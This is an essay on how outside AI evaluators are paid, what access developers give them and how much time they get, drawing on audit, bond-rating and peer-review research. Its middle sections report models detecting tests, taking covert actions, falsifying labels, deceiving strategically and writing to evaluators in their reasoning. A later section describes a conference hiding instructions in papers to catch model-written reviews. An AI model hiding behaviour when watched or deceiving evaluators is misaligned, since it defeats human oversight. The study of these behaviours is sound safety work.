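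The extra money alone was probably not enough to get auditors to do proper work. The researchers estimated that proper work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than the usual shortcuts, while the reformed system paid about 21,000 more. On average, an honest auditor therefore made less profit than one who carried on as before.

Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks each plant's auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice. Plants pay the auditors again, but at a fixed price. This version rests on the idea that letting plants choose their auditor and bargain over the fee does more damage than having them pay it. That is plausible, but the 28% reduction comes from the experiment, in which a central pool paid the auditors, not from the statewide scheme.

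Gujarat's experience applies only partly to AI. Its auditors measured known substances with standard equipment against a legal limit, so a second team could show that a figure was false. Two competent AI evaluators can disagree honestly about whether a model is dangerous, so it is much harder to prove that one of them deliberately skewed its judgement. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. The failure of Gujarat's old rules is still a warning to anyone designing AI audits, because certificates, rotation and the threat of disqualification did not keep auditors honest while the plants hired them.

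### Bond ratings when the borrower pays

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, which is closer to an AI evaluator's work than measuring dust is. In July 1974, S&P stopped charging investors for corporate bond ratings and started charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, so *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change.

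Before 1974, Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the borrower's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

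A higher rating can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers. One possible reason is that companies disclose more to an agency they have hired. AI evaluation involves a similar trade-off, because a developer may open its systems only to an evaluator it has chosen and trusts.

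Letting evaluators sell other services to the companies they evaluate is harder to defend. Baghai and Becker (2015), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, compared different agencies' ratings of the same company in India when one agency also sold it other services, such as consulting. That agency's rating was 0.3 notches higher on average, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from AA− to AA. Companies that bought these services also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so the higher ratings did not reflect lower risk. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, found that agencies rating mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities favoured issuers who brought them more business, especially on very complex deals. Complex deals leave more room for judgement, and evaluations of frontier AI models also leave a lot.

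### Who pays AI evaluators

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. This is stricter than its earlier position, when METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees, within limits that excluded senior decision-makers. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, a profile on a conference site, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

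METR accepts free access to models and what it describes as significant free tokens, which other customers pay for. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes named free access as one of METR's conflicting incentives. If a developer withdrew the free tokens, donors could probably pay for replacements, but they could not buy METR access to an unreleased model.

Donors have preferences too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that ratings can be biased towards what paying investors want, although scrutiny from a company's wider investor base can counteract this. Donors worried about AI may prefer alarming findings, while other donors have a stake in the developers. METR says some of its funding came on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big investment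 round in 2021. This is a much weaker tie to Anthropic than a fee from the company would be. Tallinn has also long warned about the dangers of AI, so it is hard to say in which direction any influence would bias METR's findings.

Commercial evaluators have more direct ties. Accenture agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models after forming a partnership, announced in December 2025, to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients, so it gains when Claude sells well. The Indian rating agencies are the nearest precedent for an evaluator with this much other business at stake. Their example isn't evidence that Accenture has softened any findings, and a firm of its size also has a reputation to protect.

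Who owns an evaluator, or might buy it, can influence its work more than fees do. Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, had Anthropic among its investors in April 2025. A company like Goodfire could hurt one of its own investors by giving it a bad evaluation. An evaluator may also hope that a developer will buy it. The sale might be worth more than many years of evaluation fees, and the hope can influence the evaluator's work even when there is no contract or offer to disclose.

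Evaluators and developers also know each other. Barnes said that METR hires people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, so an evaluator's staff may be reviewing former colleagues or future employers. Embedded evaluators also share an office with the developer's staff. In another comment, Barnes wrote that many researchers, including Barnes, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a small circle, mainly because of confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power.

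Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein argued in 1997 that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial, however honest they are. Duflo and colleagues treated their Gujarat experiment as a test of that idea, and the auditors did become more truthful when their incentives changed. But random assignment also broke up existing relationships between auditors and plants, so the experiment doesn't show that close relationships are harmless once the financial incentives are fixed.

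### METR as a check on Anthropic

In September 2026, SE Gyges published an essay titled "Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?" A sceptic can make a fair case from METR's own statements that it is not. METR needs Anthropic's permission to see anything confidential, uses Anthropic's models free of charge, and recruits from the same small field as Anthropic. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". It described its first work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots.

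Several of METR's reviews are critical, which suggests that these ties have not made it unwilling to criticise. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on Anthropic's February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses.

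This rules out the crudest version of the complaint, but a reviewer with too much sympathy for a company might still criticise its argument and accept its conclusion. In its November review, METR disputed parts of Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that catastrophic risk was low. An honest reviewer would write the same if the risk really was low, so readers can't tell from the published reviews whether sympathy influenced METR's conclusion.

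A comparison like Baghai and Becker's could test whether evaluators' ties to Anthropic bias their verdicts. Several evaluators with different ties to the company would judge the same risk report, each without seeing the others' verdicts. If those closest to Anthropic were more lenient across several reports, that would be good evidence of bias. The comparison would be expensive, and Anthropic would have to give confidential material to evaluators it knows less well.

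### Remedies and what they cost

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists every donation of at least $70,000 to the research group, including $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so readers can see how much it relies on one donor. But disclosure alone may not change behaviour. In 2010, India began requiring rating agencies to disclose their income from other services. Baghai and Becker's study depended on those disclosures, and the favourable ratings it found were issued after the rule took effect.

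A stricter approach is to ban conflicts of interest. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators that frontier companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no reward that depends on their findings. Read strictly, the condition on other business would probably exclude Accenture and other large consultancies, which have staff that small nonprofits lack. Many signatories lead or work for evaluation and assurance organisations, some of which would compete with those consultancies for the work.

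The conditions also leave gaps. A minority shareholding such as Anthropic's in Goodfire might not count as ownership, so it would be safer to ban any equity, including shares in the developer held by the evaluator's staff. Even with a ban on contingent pay, an evaluator could lose next year's contract because of what it finds this year. The letter's signatories seem aware of this, since they also ask for funding that would survive retaliation by a developer.

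One such arrangement is a common fund that developers pay into, so that no single developer pays its own evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with rules on who qualifies as an assessor and which methods they may use. Independent management would help with the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money. But if each developer can still pick any qualified assessor, lenient assessors will keep getting the work. Developers that dislike the results could also reduce their contributions together, unless they had committed the money several years in advance.

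*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers, and finance them partly through industry fees. Of the AI proposals here, this is the closest to the Gujarat reform, although the fees would be opt-in. Audits in Gujarat were compulsory and plants that skipped them risked closure, yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or claimed exemption, but Duflo and colleagues also saw signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audits. Developers with the most to hide would find a voluntary AI scheme easier to avoid.

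Random assignment also has practical drawbacks. A new evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems, and a random draw could send a biology specialist to test for cyberattacks. The clearinghouse could draw from a separate list for each speciality and keep the same evaluator for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits, where learning the client's books is expensive.

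Accreditation deals mainly with competence. Garcia and Siegel Singh want minimum standards for auditors. Desai wants defined qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work, and points out that the September 2026 White House accord with AI companies leaves independence undefined. These requirements are sensible, but they would do little about the incentive to please a client, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed. The requirements would also bring business to already accredited firms like Schellman, and expensive accreditation could keep out university groups and small nonprofits, leaving fewer evaluators to assign.

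Governments can pay for evaluations from taxes or do the work themselves. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), part of an American government report, recorded the concern that auditors become captured by those who hire them, and favoured more federal support for independent auditing. Public funding removes the client's fee but brings political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is partly why they propose private auditors under government oversight. But their clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so an administration that wanted a lenient result could pressure the people who assign the auditors.

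Developers could adopt the most useful part of the Gujarat reform without waiting for a law. A developer could pay several years of evaluation fees into an account it doesn't control and let an outside body choose the evaluator from a published list. The developer could then no longer pick a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one, though it would still control what the evaluator could see.

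## Agreeing what the evaluator may examine

A flaw outside the agreed scope cannot change a release, however good the evaluator is. Developers usually control that scope because they decide which systems to open and to whom. The access they give ranges from a login for the finished model to a desk in the developer's office. Each level can reveal faults that shallower access would miss, but developers can skip levels. For example, they can let evaluators interview staff without opening the model's internals.

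### Prompts and reasoning traces

The shallowest access, known as black-box access, lets an evaluator send prompts to a finished model and read the replies. This is enough to find out whether the model can write working attack code, or whether a trick gets past its refusals. The public can do much the same after release, so the developer reveals little by allowing it.

An evaluator can't tell from a model's replies why it behaved well. Many models write out their working before they answer, in text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and sometimes a model writes there that it may be being tested. A trace can therefore reveal that a good score may be unreliable because the model recognised the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute that Miles Brundage directs, lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that wrote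 such guesses during evaluations.

Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how much an evaluator's access can matter. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a summary of its research and tests, reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. To an evaluator who saw only the replies, that would look like a 200-fold improvement. But Astra also wrote about being in a test in 41–51% of samples. Apollo had only three days with the model, two of them with visible reasoning, and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

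The test awareness that Astra wrote down could not have hidden much falsification by itself. Suppose Astra mentioned a test in 51% of runs and falsified labels only in the others. Its falsification rate in those others would be 0.17% ÷ 0.49, or about 0.35%, which is still a hundredth of the older model's rate. A model that recognises a test without writing that down is a bigger problem, because nobody knows how many runs to discount.

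Evaluators can measure how much a model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour if they can edit its reasoning as well as read it, which black-box access doesn't allow. Apollo and OpenAI ran this experiment on o3. In one comparison, removing the reasoning about evaluation raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another, adding such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

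Traces may also become less reliable as evidence, because a model that writes its reasoning for evaluators may leave out what they would object to. When Apollo tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and asked whether it was in an evaluation, the model wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

### Checkpoints and model internals

Access to training checkpoints lets an evaluator compare a model with earlier versions of itself, which can reveal that training is making a fault worse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an example from Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for. An evaluator with only the finished model might notice this tendency, but wouldn't know whether the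 last months of training had caused it or whether more training would strengthen it.

Developers can also give the evaluator a version of the model with weaker safeguards, or let the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it a little further). Both can bring out abilities and tendencies that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Apollo includes both, along with raw reasoning traces, in the minimum access needed to test whether a model could escape human control.

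A model's internals include its activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a reply. Researchers can train a probe, a small statistical detector, to recognise the activation pattern for a particular idea. This can reveal awareness of being evaluated that the model never puts into words. Apollo reports that Anthropic found unwritten signs of this awareness in its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written signs. A newer method that turns activations into readable text found signs of awareness 16% of the time in a model that had not mentioned it.

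Those rates are less certain than a count of written remarks, since a probe can misread a pattern. But researchers can suppress the pattern to test whether it affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

Apollo proposes that outside evaluators get the same forms of access that the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show they don't need it. Apollo has an interest in getting deeper access, but this is a good default because the developer has already built the tools and decided that shallower tests were not enough for its own staff.

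### Company records and staff

An evaluator needs access to logs, internal documents and staff to find out whether a company's monitors cover every place where its staff use a model, and whether anyone reads the alerts. Even a perfect understanding of the model would not reveal this. METR relied on such access in its November review of Anthropic's risk report, because whether models had crossed the early warning threshold depended partly on how work inside the company had changed.

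Staff can explain what the records mean and mention problems that nobody wrote down, if they feel free to talk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. They worried that the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside safety organisations as they used to. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in an investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

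The three are parties to a dispute, and they acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating. But the problem they describe would weaken any evaluation that depends on interviews. A developer can let the evaluator interview anyone on staff, but the evaluator will still learn little if employees think they could lose their jobs for speaking candidly.

### What testing the final version misses

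In its September 2026 case for embedded evaluators, Apollo Research drew together three objections to relying on tests of the final checkpoint.

Some of the worst dangers may arise while the company is using the model internally. Months before the public release, a model that works against its developer could start running copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

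The second objection is that many risks depend on the controls around a model. The same model could be fairly safe in a company that monitors all its uses and dangerous in one that monitors half of them, but an evaluator who could examine only the model would give both companies the same result. The third objection is evaluation awareness. A finished model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them, whereas its training history and its conduct in real internal work are harder to fake.

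Testing earlier versions of a model can also mislead. In May 2025, Apollo reported that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. This was a valuable warning to Anthropic, but it did not establish how the released version would behave, since a developer can keep training a model after a bad result. An evaluator who tests only early checkpoints may report a fault that no longer exists. Evaluators still need to test the final version and know how it differs from earlier ones.

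### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues use differences in access to define four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions and how much it has to take on the developer's word.

At level 1, an auditor examines one system for a limited time with some non-public information. The auditor can conclude that the developer's claims about that system hold up, provided the developer was honest about what it supplied. At level 2, the auditor sees more and also examines the company, so it can judge how the developer manages risk while relying less on the developer's own statements. Level 3 gives higher confidence because the auditor has enough access to notice if something important is missing. At level 4, verification is continuous and should withstand a developer that is trying to deceive the auditor. Governments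 could rely on it to check each other's compliance with a treaty.

The levels help a reader judge how far to trust a favourable report. Even an excellent level 1 audit can reach the wrong conclusion if the developer leaves out a damaging document. Brundage and colleagues proposed level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The higher levels need methods that nobody has fully developed yet.

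### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) quotes the pledge. The evaluators were to verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. On 12 September, Sam Altman made a matching promise for OpenAI.

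The comparison with banking makes METR's position look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. "Employee-like" is also vague, since a new engineer and the head of a safety team are both employees but may have access to very different information.

On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the signatories. They set five conditions:

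1. Evaluators are independent of the developer, control what they write, and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, covering a range of risks, and lets them share their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation over unflattering findings.
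5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

The fifth condition removes most of the vagueness in the pledges. An evaluator can ask which systems the internal risk team uses and request the same ones.

### The first embedded teams

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff got company equipment and workspace. They could use internal tools and systems almost as fully as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026).

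A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, each with a separate subject: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and had not mentioned the pledge.

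| Arrangement | Team | Length | Subject | Access | Who sets the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Risks from Anthropic's models | Close to that of the internal risk-assessment team | Anthropic grants the access voluntarily |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control | Announced as selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | In dispute |
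| METR at OpenAI | — | — | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets priorities within the selected run and agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | — | 6 weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
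| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | — | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | — |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the terms. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and they can run some of their own tests. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

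OpenAI's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, limit the first phase of METR's work there to one training run. Within that run, METR can choose what to look for, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR could reach a strong conclusion about that run, but it would have much less evidence about the company's other models.

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Apollo had designed its pilot around specific claims. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research argued that a developer must be able to confidently make four claims before it can safely continue: training did not reward models for subverting their developer, demanding tests find no tendency to do so, no model attempted it during internal use, and the company would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI description of the pilot that lists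 nearly the same claims, for Apollo to assess in two stages.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" OpenAI had intended to give. Chen added that the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision during the talks. As of 5 December, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating.

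Given the word "initial", OpenAI may have meant to start with a small piece and widen the scope later, while Apollo took that piece as the limit of the whole pilot. That would reconcile the two accounts. But in its announcement, OpenAI had promised more even for the first stage, including multiple selected models and checkpoints, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. If Meinke described the offer accurately, it was narrower than the announcement. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, reached that conclusion in a memo and judged the access insufficient to assess the four claims.

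Apollo had not expected full access. It announced a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had already said the terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo complained that the scope, which it already considered too small, had then shrunk.

The four-step chain gives a rough estimate of how much scope matters. Suppose serious flaws are equally likely under each of Apollo's four claims, and evaluators may examine half of what bears on the first claim and nothing on the others. Only 12.5% of flaws would then be in scope. With the other starting values unchanged, the chance that a flaw changes a release would fall from 8.4% to 1.5% (0.125 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5). Perfect detection within that scope would raise it only to 5%.

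Apollo could still learn something useful from one part of one training run, particularly if it found a fault there. But if it found no problem in that part, its report would not show whether any model had attempted subversion during internal use, and people who remembered the November announcement might wrongly assume that Apollo had checked.

### Measured against the open letter

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to meeting the letter's condition on access. It uses the same benchmark as the signatories, the company's internal risk team, and the phrase "almost as fully" leaves only a small gap on paper. None of the OpenAI arrangements comes close to meeting the condition. Transluce rejects the comparison outright, METR's first assessment covers a single run, and Apollo's access is in dispute.

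The other conditions don't separate the two companies as clearly. On independence, METR takes no money from AI companies and Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the people Transluce sends. Goodfire is harder to classify. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are also mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked like contract work. That work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to expert help than to an outside check.

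Both developers have engaged several organisations, as the letter requires. Anthropic has engaged METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's four evaluators all work on alignment and safeguards, so its first phase doesn't cover the range of risks the signatories had in mind. OpenAI has also given them largely separate questions, which avoids duplicated work but means outsiders will rarely see two teams examine the same evidence and disagree.

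OpenAI meets the letter's demand for direct contact with the board fairly well, at least for Transluce. If Transluce cannot settle a disagreement over access with its contact at OpenAI, it can take the matter to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the full report, while both OpenAI and Anthropic can redact confidential information from the public versions.

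Protection from retaliation is the weakest point. Nothing in the public dispute shows that OpenAI has punished Apollo for speaking out. But if an evaluator complains while negotiating access, the company may respond by offering less. Transluce faces a milder version of the same problem, because its larger assessment in 2027 depends on terms it has yet to settle with OpenAI. Agreeing a fixed minimum scope in writing before the team arrives would protect evaluators better than a general promise of goodwill.

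### Reasons for limiting access

Developers have good reasons, including security, not to give evaluators access to everything. Anthropic points out that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. Each additional person with access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is also someone a thief could bribe or hack.

Trade secrets are a second reason to limit what evaluators see. Anthropic treats information about its computing resources and training as commercially sensitive. METR and Apollo both work with several competing developers, so their staff could carry a useful idea from one to another without copying any documents. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which can reduce this risk but also shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

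Customer data is different because developers can't share it freely. The letter's signatories accepted an exception for it. If applied too broadly, the exception would keep evaluators from examining much of how a model is really used. Developers could remove names and other identifying details from conversations, or let evaluators run searches that return only counts.

Most of these reasons justify controlling how evaluators handle information more than withholding it. An evaluator can sign a confidentiality agreement and work in the developer's building, on its equipment. METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's hardware, and Apollo suggests isolated environments for the most sensitive work. A developer that shows a document to dozens of ordinary employees would struggle to explain why six vetted evaluators cannot read it on the same machines. It would have a stronger case for withholding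 something that only a handful of its own staff can see.

### Access is not yet evidence

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has said that access alone does not produce evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about METR's arrangement with Anthropic. She argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

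For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used unusually deep access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted from the public version had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. More documents would not necessarily have helped, because Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

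It therefore makes sense to start from the conclusion an evaluator hopes to reach and work back to the access it needs. Apollo Research recommends designing embedded evaluations to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. For each claim, the evaluator and developer can write down what evidence would disprove it and where that evidence would be. If the evaluator can't look there, they should agree before the work starts that the report will draw no conclusion about that claim, so that nobody mistakes the omission for approval.

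Suppose a company claims that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, and an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen internal sessions and finds no attempt. If the evaluator would recognise any attempt it read, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one case in the sample (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a company that runs ten million sessions a month, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 10,000 attempts a month. To lower that limit to ten, the evaluator would need to examine about three million sessions, which would require automated searches across the full logs.

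The calculation also depends on who chooses the sample. If the developer picks the 3,000 sessions, even with good intentions, it may leave out the experimental projects where trouble is most likely, and the evaluator then can't draw any conclusion about the sessions it hasn't seen. An agreement to provide "a large number of transcripts" is therefore much less useful than one that lets the evaluator search the logs and choose which transcripts to read.

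## Allowing enough time, people and reward

An evaluator who is allowed to examine anything still needs enough time and people to do it. Journals and conferences have studied this problem for decades because most of their reviewers are busy volunteers, and several have tested whether deadlines or payment help.

### The hours reviewers give

Publons, a company that kept records of academic reviewing, surveyed more than 11,000 researchers for its *Global State of Peer Review* (2018). The median review took five hours. Editors needed an average of 2.4 invitations for each completed review in 2017, up from 1.9 in 2013. Fox, Albert and Vines (2017) found a similar trend at six journals in ecology and evolution, where the share of invitations that led to a review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

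A small group of reviewers does much of the peer review. Publons found that 10% of reviewers wrote half of the reviews. *The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature* (Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues, 2016) estimated that reviewers spent 63.4 million hours reviewing in 2015, and that the busiest 5% contributed 18.9 million of them, about 30%. It also estimated that there were more than enough qualified researchers to meet the demand. Journals were short of willing reviewers and kept going back to the same people.

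*What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review for a General Medical Journal?* (Black, van Rooyen and colleagues, 1998) found that the quality of peer reviews at the *BMJ* rose with the time spent on them up to about three hours, then levelled off. However, reviewers chose how long to spend, and those who struggled with a paper may have taken longer. The study also measured quality by rating the reviews, not by counting the errors they caught.

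The length of a review is a poor guide to its quality. At the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, Goldberg and colleagues lengthened some reviews without adding information and asked people to rate both versions. The longer versions scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Someone who judges an AI evaluation by the length of its report could easily make the same mistake.

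### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014, the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted about 22.5% of the papers, so each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees choosing at random at the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on about 35% (2 × 0.225 × 0.775), so the reviewers did only a little better than chance.

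In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. By then, submissions had grown from about 1,700 to more than 9,000, and the conference had recruited many new reviewers. Decisions were already inconsistent in 2014, so growth can't be the main cause of the inconsistency, although submissions have since more than doubled again.

These experiments measure only how often committees agree, and two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence later followed up on the 2014 papers and found that higher review scores went with more citations among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. Reviewers seem to have been fairly good at recognising weak papers but poor at ranking strong ones. This gives AI developers a reason to have two teams answer the same question independently, at least occasionally. If the teams disagree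 a quarter of the time, a single favourable verdict deserves much less confidence than it usually gets.

### Reviews written by language models

Some overloaded reviewers have had chatbots write their reviews. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. The practice had spread by late 2025, when Pangram, a company that sells detection software, estimated that 21% of the roughly 75,800 reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference were written entirely by models.

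Rules against using language models to review papers are hard to enforce, but the ICML conference caught violations in 2026 by hiding instructions in the papers. A person would not see the instructions, but a language model would follow them and put telltale phrases in the review. The conference then rejected 497 papers because reviewers connected with them had used a model after agreeing not to.

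Open use of AI in peer review has gone better. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues had a model comment on reviewers' drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, another AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled machine review, which took less than a day in all. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred these to human reviews for technical accuracy, among other things. The survey recorded the preferences of people who could not check every point, but it does mean that reading papers carefully is a less scarce skill than it was.

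### Paying reviewers

In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) tested incentives on 1,500 reviewers at the *Journal of Public Economics*. They randomly gave each reviewer a six-week deadline, a six-week deadline with a warning that the journal would publish their turnaround times, a four-week deadline, or a four-week deadline with $100 for meeting it.

The shorter deadline cut the median time from 48 days to 36, and the cash cut it by about eight more days. Most of the cash's effect came in the last week before the deadline, around the time the journal sent its reminders. Reviewers in every group got reminders, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. The threat of publicity saved only about two days overall, but it worked better on tenured professors, who cared less about the money.

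None of this had much effect on whether people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. Chetty and colleagues measured quality by the report's length and whether the editor followed its advice, neither of which would reveal a missed error.

Squazzoni, Bravo and Takács (2013) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?* They had students play a game in which investors entrusted money to a partner, who decided how much to return, while referees rated the partners' conduct. Investors and partners cooperated better when the referees got no reward. Squazzoni and colleagues suggest that payment displaces a sense of duty. This may be right for small rewards among volunteers, but the experiment involved no manuscripts or experts. In Chetty's trial, reviewers who had received cash were no slower once the payments stopped, so money did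 no lasting harm, at least in that case.

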